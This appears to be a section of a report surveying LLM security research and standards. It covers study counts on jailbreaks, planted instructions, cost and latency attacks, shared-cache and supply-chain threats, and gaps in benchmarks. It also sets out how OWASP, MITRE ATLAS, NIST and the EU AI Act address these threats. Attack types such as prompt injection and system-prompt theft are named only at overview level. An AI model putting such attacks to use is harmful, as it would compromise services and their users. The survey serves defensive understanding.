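Relays that pool customers' requests and chatbots that unpack padded messages have undone providers' protections in practice. Researchers rarely look for such problems. Only 7 of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed covered more than one layer of the system, and each of those dealt with a single security goal. None tested whether trusted hardware still protects users when it runs a shared cache.

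### Where the research has gone

Of the 120 studies, 52 are on attacks, 18 on measurement and 50 on defences. Behavioural integrity, which includes jailbreaks and planted instructions, is a concern in 44.2% of the studies, while 13.3% concern service integrity, availability and cost, or accountability. None of the 50 defences addresses attacks on cost or supply-chain attackers. Providers are the adversary in 20 of the defences but in only 6 of the 70 attack and measurement studies, so researchers have built many protections against dishonest providers but have seldom checked what providers actually do.

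Behavioural integrity is the best-studied area, yet eight of its 20 defences had no adaptive evaluation. Seven had a partial one and five had a full one.

These percentages probably understate the real imbalance, because Zhou and colleagues took only a representative sample of work on behavioural integrity but tried to find every study on the neglected goals. They also searched only up to June 2026 and covered recent work less completely, with 28 studies from 2025 compared with 55 from 2024.

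No defence in the collection addresses cost, partly because of how the studies were chosen. Gu and colleagues' survey of latency attacks reviews a range of defences that limit computation, many of them from outside language-model research. Both Khan's work on token budgets and the limits on agents' tool results also address cost directly. SafeKV is the collection's only defence for shared caches, but KVGov, Mirage and Isonomy have since appeared. PickleBall, from 2025, defends against malicious model files. These areas are still small, but the count alone leaves out some of the most practical defences.

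A larger count by Iyer and colleagues shows a similar pattern. It drew on 932 papers and identified 1,350 distinct jailbreaks and 103 attacks that disrupt a service. The share of attacks aimed at safety training fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, as researchers turned to agents. Standard tests have not kept up. Iyer and colleagues divided attacks into 24 combinations of target and technique, and three leading benchmarks covered at most six. None of the six benchmarks they examined tested service disruption, so a good score on all of them would not show whether someone could run up the help desk's bill.

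### What standards and the law require

| Document | Status | Relevant threats or duties | Attacks on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | Guidance for developers and security teams | Injection, disclosure, excessive agency, supply chain, poisoning | Included |
| MITRE ATLAS | Catalogue of attack techniques | Extraction, injection, jailbreaks, supply chain | Included |
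| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and Generative AI Profile | Voluntary framework | Privacy, information security, third-party components, provenance | Not listed as a risk |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Cybersecurity for some systems and models; marking of synthetic content | Not among the attacks that Zhou and colleagues cite from Article 15 |

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its current list of the top 10 security risks for LLM applications in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the first three as prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that excessive agency rose from sixth place, and that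 unbounded consumption, which includes attacks on cost, rose from tenth to sixth.

OWASP ranks prompt injection first, based more on practitioners' judgement than on a count of harm. It would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be right, but companies may also fail to notice attacks, or attackers may find other methods easier. Whatever the exact ranking, OWASP advises developers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

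The new Agent Control Standard may help developers put this into practice. OWASP (2026) announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation, to extend its guidance to controls that operate while an agent is running.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Zhou and colleagues, who consulted it in November 2026, list entries for extracting data through a model's interface, stealing system prompts, denying service and running up costs. A security team can use ATLAS to check that its plans cover the known techniques, but the catalogue sets no requirements. The framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is for managing risk within an organisation. Its Generative AI Profile, published in 2024, includes specific actions on content provenance but covers the secrecy of model weights only indirectly.

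The EU AI Act creates legal duties for some systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist poisoned data and models, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out adversarial testing and protect their models from cyberattack. Article 50 requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content. A help desk that answers questions about VPNs would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 15 would give it little direct protection. The company might benefit from Article 55 if it rents one of the largest models.

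Zhou and colleagues found that none of the frameworks they examined requires a provider to let customers verify which model answered or how many tokens it used. They used OWASP's 2025 list, but none of the ten categories in the 2026 edition covers dishonest providers either. A company that wants these checks has to ask for them in its contract, such as a right to audit usage records and a duty on the provider to disclose any change of model or precision.
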